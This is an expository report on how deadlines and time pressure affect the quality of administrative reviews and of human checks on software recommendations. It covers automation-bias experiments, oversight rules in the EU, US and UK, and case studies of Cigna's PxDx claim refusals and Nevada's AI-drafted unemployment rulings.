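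Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to make this kind of comparison for the faster drug reviews that followed the 1992 user-fee law. Earlier approval gives patients a drug sooner and gives its maker longer to sell it before the patent expires. They estimated that drug makers gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion, depending on how much market power a patent gives the maker. They put the total at $14 billion to $31 billion.

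They converted that total into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They compared this with a loss of at most 56,000 years of life from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. They called the latter figure an extreme upper bound because they had assumed that the law was to blame for every such withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

The life-years gained were converted from dollars at $100,000 each and include the drug makers' profits. Consumers' gains alone come to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, still more than 56,000. But the comparison depends on the dollar value assigned to a life-year. In a later summary, Philipson and Sun put the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The higher figure is roughly the value of 56,000 life-years at $300,000 each, and it exceeds the low estimate of consumers' gains by more than $9 billion.

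A single bad approval could also overturn the result. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 and left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, about 44 percent of them fatal. Even the lower figure implies about 38,700 deaths. If each person who died lost more than eight years of life, the life-years lost to Vioxx alone would exceed the highest estimate of life-years gained. The "extreme upper bound" may therefore be too low. But an FDA official disputed Graham's figures, and a slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway, so the case doesn't show that the deadlines did more harm than good.

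Slow patent decisions are costly too. Frakes and Wasserman cite a 2010 estimate by the consultancy London Economics that one more year of delay at the American, European and Japanese patent offices costs the world economy $9.2 billion. They also cite research finding that long waits interfered with licensing, job creation and new product launches.

This evidence supports the case for faster review but doesn't show that deadlines improve decisions. Philipson and colleagues value the benefit of getting drugs sooner and subtract any loss of safety. The 1992 law also paid for more reviewers, so the increase in speed can't be attributed to the deadlines alone.

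### Waiting time and reading time

Faster decisions need not be less accurate if the time saved is time when nobody was reading. In a hypothetical office, four cases arrive every day, or 1,460 a year, and each needs ten hours of reading. Ten reviewers who each read for 1,460 hours a year can just keep up. But the office fell behind some years ago, and every new case now waits 300 days, so 1,200 cases are waiting.

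The queue will stay at 1,200 indefinitely, even though the office has enough reviewers for the cases that arrive, because it never gets the chance to catch up. To cut the wait to 60 days, it has to shrink the queue to 240 cases. That means reading 960 extra cases once, which takes 9,600 hours. It can meet a 60-day deadline by the end of a year in several ways:

| What the office does | Reading time per case that year | Result |
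|---|---|---|
| Adds the equivalent of 6.6 reviewers for one year | 10 hours | Everyone waits 60 days, and ten reviewers are enough again |
| Has the same ten reviewers decide all 2,420 cases | 6 hours | Everyone waits 60 days, but a year's decisions got a shallower review |
| Has the same ten reviewers take new cases first | 10 hours | New cases wait 60 days, and 960 old ones stay unread |

In the first row, the wait falls by 240 days without reducing any reviewer's reading time. In the second row, reviewers meet the same deadline by cutting their reading time by 40 percent for a year.

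The third row would look like a success in any report that covered only recent applications. This is one reason to publish the age of pending cases along with the average wait for decided ones.

A shorter queue might also improve decisions where evidence gets worse with time. An asylum applicant interviewed after 60 days probably remembers events better than one interviewed after 300, but the research on asylum decisions described above didn't test this. The arithmetic supports only the claim that review would be faster at the same quality, provided that somebody pays for the 9,600 hours.

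### Holding an office to a date

Without a deadline, an agency can say for years that a case is under consideration, and outsiders have no agreed date after which they can call it late. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) treats control over timing as one of the basic ways Congress, the president and the courts control agencies. Other ways include restrictions on appointing and removing officials, changes in funding, and the White House budget office's review of proposed decisions. Gersen and O'Connell thought scholars had largely overlooked timing.

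A deadline lets legislators count missed deadlines and gives an applicant a clearer basis for a lawsuit. Courts can also impose deadlines. Mastrodimos (2023) cites a case in which an appeals court upheld an order requiring the Department of Energy to remove at least a ton of plutonium from South Carolina within two years.

But agencies miss many of their deadlines. Mastrodimos puts the number of missed statutory deadlines at more than 1,400. Congress may also set more deadlines than an agency can meet. One 1984 law on hazardous waste gave the Environmental Protection Agency at least 44.

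When an agency can't do everything on time, work without a deadline is likely to wait. Suppose each reviewer in the invented office is paid for 2,000 hours a year and spends 540 of them on work other than reading: training, checking colleagues' decisions and answering letters. A manager who needs 9,600 hours to shorten the queue could take 5,400 of them from those tasks. Reviewers would then lose less reading time that year, but they would learn less and catch fewer of each other's mistakes. Something like this happened in auditing, where small companies with unchanged deadlines waited longer because their auditors had other clients with shorter deadlines.

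The user-fee law is the best example of a deadline bringing in resources. Drug makers probably wouldn't have agreed to pay the FDA without a promise of timely decisions.

Such a bargain can make review better as well as faster, because an office with more staff can spend more hours on each file. Nobody measured hours per application at the FDA, so it is unknown whether this happened there. Any improvement would also come from the money, which the office gets by accepting the deadline. An office that accepts a deadline without new staff gets only the pressure, as happened to American patent examiners when their output goals rose in October 2025.

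### Whether deadlines stop people putting work off

People also postpone unpleasant work. A reviewer with three difficult files and a month to decide them may leave all three to the last week, when she has too little time to read any of them properly. Spacing out the deadlines might make her start sooner and read more.

For more than 20 years, the best-known evidence for this came from Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002). In one study, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three texts, each containing 100 errors. Those with weekly deadlines corrected 136 errors on average, while those with a single deadline at the end corrected 71. In the other main study, students with evenly spaced deadlines for three papers got better grades than students who chose their own dates.

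The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson had examined the proofreading data in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026) and concluded that someone had tampered with or fabricated them. Of the 20 people with a single final deadline, 18 had a "twin" who made exactly the same number of corrections as they did on each of the three texts. People who did well on one text were hardly more likely to do well on the next, which is very odd for three nearly identical tasks. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, the same team found that 13 of the 49 final grades of students who set their own deadlines didn't follow the formula behind the rest. Twelve of the 13 differences favoured the retracted paper's hypothesis.

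Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, asked for the retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Ariely said the data couldn't be trusted and that he wasn't sure how this had happened. The paper's findings on performance therefore no longer count as evidence.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 people. Looking for defects in a text is fairly close to a reviewer's job, and the experimenters knew the right answers because they had planted the errors. Participants earned 20 cents for each error they found and lost $2 for each day late. Weekly deadlines made no detectable difference to errors found, days late or pay. A nearly identical run with 120 people the year before gave much the same result.

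Hyndman and Bisin could have missed a modest benefit. They chose their sample size to detect effects as large as those in the original paper, which were implausibly large, and fewer than half of their participants finished all three texts. Interim deadlines led people to do the work earlier, but not better. People who reported spending more time on a text found more errors, about 16 more for each extra hour. That fits the premise that less time reading means a shallower review, though keener participants may have both read longer and tried harder.

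In two other experiments that Hyndman and Bisin describe, deadlines made people less likely to finish. Burger and colleagues (2011) offered students $95 to log 75 hours of study over five weeks. More than 60 percent succeeded without interim deadlines, compared with about 40 percent of those who also had to log roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. The extra requirement may itself explain some of that gap, because a student who fell short in one week could fail even if she later made up the hours. Bisin and Hyndman accepted no late work in their own earlier experiment, published in 2020. Participants put the tasks off until shortly before the deadline, underestimated how hard the tasks were, and ran out of time.

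Students paid small sums to proofread meaningless text may not behave like professional reviewers, who have managers and careers. Patent examiners are a closer comparison, and they seem to procrastinate too. Before the patent office began rewarding quick reviews in 2011, senior examiners finished about 42 percent of their first reviews on the last day of each fortnight, compared with the 10 percent expected if they had worked evenly over ten working days. Frakes and Wasserman cite their earlier finding that this bunching increased when examiners began working from home, where supervisors see less of them.

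The pattern hardly changed when Frakes and Wasserman adjusted for features such as the number and length of an application's claims, which suggests that it was not mainly due to examiners saving the hardest applications for last. They also point out that putting off hard applications is still procrastination.

The fortnightly deadline had given examiners a date to work toward without making them start early, and may even have encouraged them to wait. The 2011 bonuses were small, but they made every day of delay count. An examiner could earn a quarterly bonus of 0.25 to 0.75 percent of salary, and up to another 1 percent for a consistently good year. Among senior examiners, the last-day share halved, and the average time from first review to final outcome fell from 286 days in 2008–2010 to 245 in 2012–2014. So a time limit that rewards each day saved can move effort earlier, and here it led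 to faster decisions.

### Looking for a rise in accuracy

The case for deadlines would be stronger with evidence that they make reviewers more accurate. Month-end targets may have prevented some mistaken refusals of Black mortgage applicants, but the loan officers also had quotas to fill. In some experiments, moderate time pressure helped auditors ignore irrelevant facts, but those experiments tested single judgements.

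The patent reform at first looks like a better example. Senior examiners made decisions faster, and their error rate, judged against European decisions on the same inventions, fell from 32.4 percent in the three years before 2011 to 28.8 percent in the three years after.

Other changes over those years could have caused the fall, so Frakes and Wasserman compared senior examiners with junior ones. Juniors needed a supervisor's signature before they got credit for a decision, which gave them less control over its timing and less reason to respond to the new rewards. Compared with the juniors, the seniors became faster but neither more nor less accurate. Because the rewards applied to both groups, this comparison would not reveal any gain in accuracy they shared.

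## Reviewing a machine's recommendation under time pressure

When software has already proposed an answer, a patent examiner or loan officer only has to decide whether to accept it, instead of working one out from the application. Agreeing usually takes one click, while disagreeing requires a reason and perhaps an awkward talk with a manager if the override turns out badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree, and making sure that overriding the software doesn't hurt the career of someone with a throughput target. Requiring a reason either way would even out the work, although a hurried reviewer could still paste in the same sentence every time.

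The software's record also gives the reviewer good reason to agree with it. If it is right in 90 percent of cases, she is in the same position as the reviewer in the drift-diffusion example, where 90 percent of files deserved approval. With only 15 minutes per file, she would accept 96 percent of the wrong recommendations. She leans toward the software's answer, whether that is approval or refusal, so haste makes her more likely to refuse a sound application when the software recommends refusing it.

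The example assumes that she knows how accurate the software is and that her evidence is independent of the software's. If she overrates its accuracy, she will rely on it too much. If she only rereads the form the software has processed, she may repeat its mistakes even if she has four hours.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation when the available evidence shows it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Several experiments have tested whether time pressure makes automation bias more common.

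### Pathologists with a ten-second timer

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples: 25 pathologists, two trainee pathologists and one other staff member. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each looked at 20 tissue images and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Doctors need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

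The participants first made all 20 estimates alone. After a two-week break, they judged the same images again, this time with an estimate from software that was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| | No timer | Ten-second timer |
|---|---|---|
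| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the software | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The timer added 1.7 points to the error of pathologists working alone but only 0.5 points when they had the software. Good advice seems to have reduced the effect of time pressure, and hurried pathologists with the software did slightly better than unhurried ones without it. But the difference between 1.7 and 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Everyone used the software in the second round, so practice may also explain some of the improvement.

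Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias using a threshold of 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. They counted every case in which someone had been on the correct side of the threshold when working alone and then followed the machine's wrong estimate to the other side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. It was equally frequent with and without the timer, at 19 of 280 assessments each.

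With so few cases, the equal counts are weak evidence that time pressure has no effect. Even if all the assessments were independent, the timer could have raised or lowered the true rate by about four percentage points. The 7 percent also understates how often people followed misleading advice, because the 560 assessments include many in which the software was right. Correct advice moved people to the right side of the threshold only 29 times, so by this count the software caused more wrong answers than it corrected, although it reduced the average error.

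When the software did mislead people, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the timer and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. However, they had too few cases for their usual statistical tests, and the errors within each group varied so much that chance could explain the difference.

The evidence that the timer increased reliance on the software is firmer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the software's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. If a pathologist's own estimate were 20 percent and the software's were 40 percent, her final estimate at those averages would be 29.6 percent without the timer and 30.8 percent with it, a small change.

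Relying more on the advice can be reasonable, because someone who has had less time to look at an image has less reason to trust her own estimate. But it does harm when the advice is bad, and the participants moved toward bad advice too, though not as far as toward good advice.

A countdown on every image also differs from most workplace time pressure. Pathologists usually have a batch of specimens to finish, so they can spend longer on a difficult one and make up the time on others.

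### Lay people with more or less time

Time pressure had larger effects in some earlier experiments with members of the public. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules. About half saw timers on the screen, including one that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The best medicine scored 1 and a correct but inferior one scored 0.5. The software alone would have averaged 0.70.

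| | Score without timers | Score with timers | Faulty recommendations accepted without timers | Faulty recommendations accepted with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Recommendation shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then recommendation | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

When the recommendation came first, people under time pressure accepted many more faulty recommendations, but their score barely fell. People without the software lost 15 points under the same pressure. The software therefore prevented most of the loss that haste would otherwise have caused, even though it misled hurried people more often.

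Giving an answer before seeing the recommendation made hurried people less likely to accept faulty advice. They also spent 55 seconds on each puzzle instead of 41, and their scores were not significantly better.

In a separate experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off for the same 159 people. After working with a timer, people kept working at about the same speed without it. If an office relaxes a tight time limit, its reviewers may therefore take a while to start reading carefully again.

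In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would catch a machine's errors. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, and told them that the software making recommendations was 85 percent accurate. They planted errors by reversing some of its correct recommendations. People rejected 48 percent of the planted errors with ten seconds per case and 67 percent with 25 seconds. They rejected only about 10 percent of the other recommendations at either time limit, so the extra time didn't simply make them more likely to reject recommendations in general. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, since the data fit a gain of anywhere from 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

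Few offices can give every case more time, so Rastogi and colleagues also tried giving people more time only when the software's confidence was low. In an experiment with 479 people, one group had 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and ten seconds for high-confidence ones. Their overall accuracy was 61.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for a group given the first group's average time on every case.

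Another group got the same schedule and also saw whether the software's confidence was high or low. When a low-confidence recommendation was wrong, this group was right 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for the group that didn't see the confidence level. The experiment can't separate the effect of showing the confidence level from that of the extra time, because nobody saw the confidence level without the schedule.

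People who saw no recommendation got 61.8 percent of the same cases right, also with 25 seconds each. Seeing a wrong recommendation thus lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and the label restored only about six of those points. More time alone helps little once the reviewer has seen the wrong answer.

### Whichever answer came first

People sometimes follow a machine's recommendation less when they are rushed. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people gave their own answer before they saw the software's suggestion. Those who had longer to make the final decision were more likely to follow the software. The effect of changing the time they had for their first look varied by task.

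Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest an explanation that fits both this result and the one from Rastogi and colleagues. People under time pressure tend to stay near whichever answer came first, because moving away from it takes time. Haste should therefore mainly make them accept wrong advice if the recommendation comes first, and reject correct advice if their own answer does.

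*Offloading Score* (2026) says there is robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. That is too strong for cases where people answer before seeing the machine's recommendation. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people relied less on automation when time was critical.

An office that wants to reduce automation bias could ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the software's. This makes sense if reviewers judge the case well without help. If the software is much more accurate than they are, this step would lead them to overrule more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

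### Experts doing their own work

The people in the alien and student experiments weren't experts and had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) identifies nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. Two others gave experts tasks unlike their jobs. The few that had experts do their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of automation bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also matched the experts to the task.

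This pattern suggests that expertise protects reviewers, but motivation may explain it just as well. Ziadeh and Knoche point out that online workers try to finish many tasks as fast as possible. A benefits officer with a high volume target has a similar incentive, so she might behave more like an online worker than like an expert in an unhurried experiment. The count is also weak evidence of the size of the effect, since a small study can miss a real bias.

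Experience made more difference than the timer among the pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, and reliance on the software fell by 0.06 with each higher band. The gap between the top and bottom bands is therefore about 0.18, three times the effect of the timer. But only two participants were in the bottom band. An experienced person who relies less on software may also ignore good advice.

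Experts can also benefit from recommendations when they are in a hurry. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 clinicians from six health systems a limited time to decide whether patients in 12 simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians took no longer to decide when software gave them a summary and a recommendation than when they worked without it, and they were more likely to be right, even though some recommendations were wrong. The recommendation appeared after the case description, by which time many had formed a view, so it often served as a check on their thinking. Everyone worked under a time limit, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the limit itself.

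Some errors are hard even for experts to see. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from software. They were as likely to follow software that discriminated as software designed to be fair. According to the European Commission, participants in interviews put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

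Longer reviews probably wouldn't have solved this problem. If software recommends refusing a woman a loan, nothing in her file shows whether it would have approved a man with the same finances. A reviewer would have to compare many decisions to find out.

### Loans and debt claims

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers varied whether loan evaluators could see the main signals behind an algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators improved decisions when they overrode the algorithm mainly in cases where it seemed to contradict itself. Working this way, they and the algorithm did better together than either did alone. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

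This kind of contradiction is useful to a hurried reviewer because she may spot it without rereading the whole application. But the experiment didn't vary how long evaluators had, so it can't show whether they would still notice contradictions under a tight deadline.

Software can also save reviewers time by helping them find evidence. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can give the other side a default judgment, but a person may still need to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25 percent less time on each requirement when they used an assistant that supplied citations. Correct rejections rose by 33 points for one type of major error, so the assistant did not just make reviewers approve claims faster.

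This comparison is between reviewers with and without software, not between longer and shorter time limits. It suggests that an office could shorten some reviews without making them less thorough, as long as it cuts only the time the software saves.

### When a hurried reviewer adds accuracy

A reviewer improves on the software only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer who corrects half of the 100 errors gains 50 correct decisions. If she also overturns 6 percent of the 900 correct answers, she loses 54, leaving four fewer correct decisions than the software would have made alone.

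Rastogi and colleagues express the accuracy of a person and a machine together in the same terms. For cases with two possible answers, their formula gives the largest share of correct recommendations that a reviewer can overturn before she does net harm:

| Accuracy of the software | If she catches half of its errors | If she catches a tenth of its errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
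| 99% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

As software improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and is more likely to be wrong when she rejects a recommendation. Giving her more time may not help if it makes her doubt correct and incorrect recommendations alike. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who deliberated longer rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. This is only a correlation, and people may have taken longer over the cases they found confusing.

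In the alien experiment, hurried people who saw the software's recommendation first scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the software alone, and took 41 seconds per puzzle. The software was often wrong, all the evidence was on the screen, and people could easily check the reason it gave.

Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into two halves by how often they accepted faulty recommendations. Under time pressure, only the half that accepted fewer did significantly better than the software alone. The split is partly circular, because accepting a faulty recommendation lowers a person's score. But the result was similar when the researchers sorted people by their behavior in the first ten minutes and scored them on the next ten.

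By contrast, the careful reviewer in the drift-diffusion example, with 15 minutes per file, hardly improves on the software's 90 percent, so she adds little but delay. She would improve decisions more in the same 15 minutes if she had information the software lacked, for example from a phone call with the applicant, or if the software marked the cases where it was likely to be wrong.

Reviewers may not ration their attention this way unprompted. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check software's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades, where a small correction could change a student's result. If 20 answers were borderline,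 reviewers could spend a minute on each, but they would miss any clear mistakes among the other 62.

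## Rules and records on how long people take to review automated decisions

The time people have to review automated decisions at work depends on their managers and, increasingly, on law. Legislators and regulators in Europe and the United States have written some rules that limit how long an answer may take and others that call for reviewers to have enough time. None of these rules sets a minimum number of minutes, and few organisations publish how long their reviewers spend.

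### Limits on how long an answer may take

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through an app. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask the company to review that decision, or any other decision that software made or supported, and the company must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks of receiving the request.

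The directive also gives the company two weeks to correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, counted from "the adoption of the decision", which, read literally, means the original decision. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but on that reading it must correct any infringement by 15 March. To be safe, it would have to answer her within five days of her request.

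If the platform never replies, the directive does not automatically reopen the account, so the suspension presumably stands until a regulator or court steps in. The deterrent is a fine, with the same maximum as fines for serious breaches of EU data protection law.

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft. Most of the EU's estimated 43 million platform workers therefore can't yet count on an answer within two weeks.

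The California Privacy Protection Agency has written regulations for businesses that let software make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. A business must let people opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. It has 45 days to answer an appeal, and can take another 45 if it needs them. Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

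American health insurers often require approval, called prior authorization, before a patient has an expensive treatment. Since January 2026, a federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services rule has required many publicly funded plans to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and other requests within seven days, whether or not software helps to decide them. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public scheme for older people, a late decision counts as a refusal, which the patient can appeal. An overloaded insurer that missed these deadlines would therefore wrongly refuse some requests rather than wrongly approve them.

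A deadline set in days needn't change how many minutes a reviewer spends on a case. According to an article excerpted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, internal dashboards at the insurer Cigna in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization and two to five minutes for most drug requests. The new rule allows seven days, or 10,080 minutes, so a four-minute review takes up 0.04 percent of that time. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the cases well in four minutes. A longer legal deadline would not have helped them unless Cigna had also allowed more time per case.

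### Rules that ask for enough time

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. That support could include time, but the Act doesn't say how much time a review needs.

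These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Besides its two-week limits, the Platform Work Directive requires "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions. It also protects overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, which could matter as much as the time they have.

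In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, asks organisations to give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time for review". The paper gives advice and does not interpret the law. It also explains that the time needed depends on the task, since confirming that a photograph shows somebody driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

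The EDPS adds that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that between 2016 and 2019 compared tax and benefit records and sent people debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their performance targets rewarded volume.

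British law does not prescribe how long a review must take, but perfunctory sign-off has a legal consequence. Under a change Parliament made in 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, even if a person clicked to approve it. The decision may still be lawful, but the organisation must provide safeguards, such as a way to contest it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, applied this test to recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. Most of the employers it spoke to believed their managers made the decisions and the software only helped, but the evidence suggested otherwise, especially where managers faced many applications. In the ICO's example, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager knows she should review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates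 and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even if the same manager weighs up the green candidates properly. Two applicants for the same job can therefore have different rights. The manager behaves like the busy Chinese loan officers who saved time mostly on applicants they already expected to refuse.

A fast review can pass the British test if the person really considered the case and could have changed the result. The ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, comes closer to regulating time. In it, the ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and "appropriate time", and to log each override with the reasons for it. The ICO also suggests, as an option, "mystery shopping", which means deliberately giving reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful, much like planting cases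 with a known answer. The ICO's fuller guidance on automated decisions was still a draft, open for consultation, when the ICO published its recruitment findings.

An organisation could meet every deadline in these rules with very short reviews. Suppose a platform receives 5,000 requests in a fortnight and has two reviewers, who each spend 70 hours reading them. They can answer everyone on time by spending about 100 seconds on each request. The rules don't give a number for "sufficient human resources", so a regulator or court would have to decide whether 140 hours was enough. A courier who suspected that nobody had read her request would need the platform's records to prove it.

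### What three systems have disclosed

Some of those records are public for three systems. In the table, agreeing with the software means accepting its answer, whether to approve or to refuse.

| System | Time per case | How often reviewers agreed with the software | Reversals on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna, claims for low-cost tests, 2022 | 1.2 seconds on average | Not published | Not published |
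| Nevada, unemployment appeals, 2026 | 10 to 30 minutes expected | Not published | Not published |
| Poland, sorting of job seekers, from 2014 | Not published | 99.4% | Not published |

### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a doctor bills Cigna for certain tests, the software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of accepted reasons for the test. If it isn't, a Cigna doctor signs off on the refusal, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

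Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 decisions, or about 100 hours in total. They signed refusals in batches rather than looking at each claim for 1.2 seconds. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each. Former employees said that the doctors never saw the patients' records.

The main reason for this speed was cost. No deadline seems to have caused it, though Cigna did send its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team behind the system, explained that Cigna used to pay many small claims unread because reviewing them cost more than paying. In 2014 the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. An ordinary refusal could cost a few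 hundred dollars to process, so refusing these claims would have lost money if a doctor had reviewed each one that way.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could refuse claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, was used only after treatment, and matched codes without using artificial intelligence. In a longer reply, Cigna added that the software automatically paid 94 percent of the claims it checked, and that a doctor's office could resubmit a refused claim with an updated code. If the 300,000 refusals were the other 6 percent, the system handled about five million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them without a doctor's review.

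The 94 percent is the software's approval rate, and it doesn't show how often a Cigna doctor declined to sign a refusal. Cigna's best defence is that the decision depends only on whether two codes match. If so, a doctor who sees that they don't match has seen all the relevant evidence, like the clerk who checks a birth certificate. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* points out that Medicare has similar rules. But requiring a doctor's review makes little sense unless something in the patient's record might change the decision.

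In the case that ProPublica followed, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's deficiency. When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor found it justified, and Cigna paid. The doctor who heard the first appeal presumably spent more than a second on it, so haste wasn't the only problem. RACmonitor notes that ProPublica's article doesn't give the diagnosis codes on the original bill, so a coding mistake may have triggered the refusal.

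Appeals show little about whether the refusals that nobody challenged were right. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal, and many would rather pay a small bill than argue. According to congressional committee figures reported by ProPublica, patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization and won about 80 percent of those appeals. Appeals therefore reversed about 16 of every 100 refusals. If PxDx appeals succeeded as often, they would reverse only four in 100.

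The courts have not settled whether the practice was lawful. In 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a class action proceed, partly because Cigna's own rules called for a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He also found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had refused them (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). In a joint filing, the two sides said that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that the trial was due on 30 November 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). Those documents could show how often the doctors disagreed with the software.

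### Nevada's unemployment appeals

A Nevada referee checking a ruling drafted by software should have much more time than Cigna's doctors had. When somebody appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, the state's employment department, DETR, holds a hearing. Google software then reads the transcript, the documents and the relevant law, and drafts a ruling for the referee to sign. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported in 2024 that a referee who disagreed with the draft would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy.

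Officials have given different figures for how long this check takes. Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that referees could spend three to five minutes on it. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that by March 2026 a spokesperson put it at 10 to 30 minutes, plus five minutes for the software.

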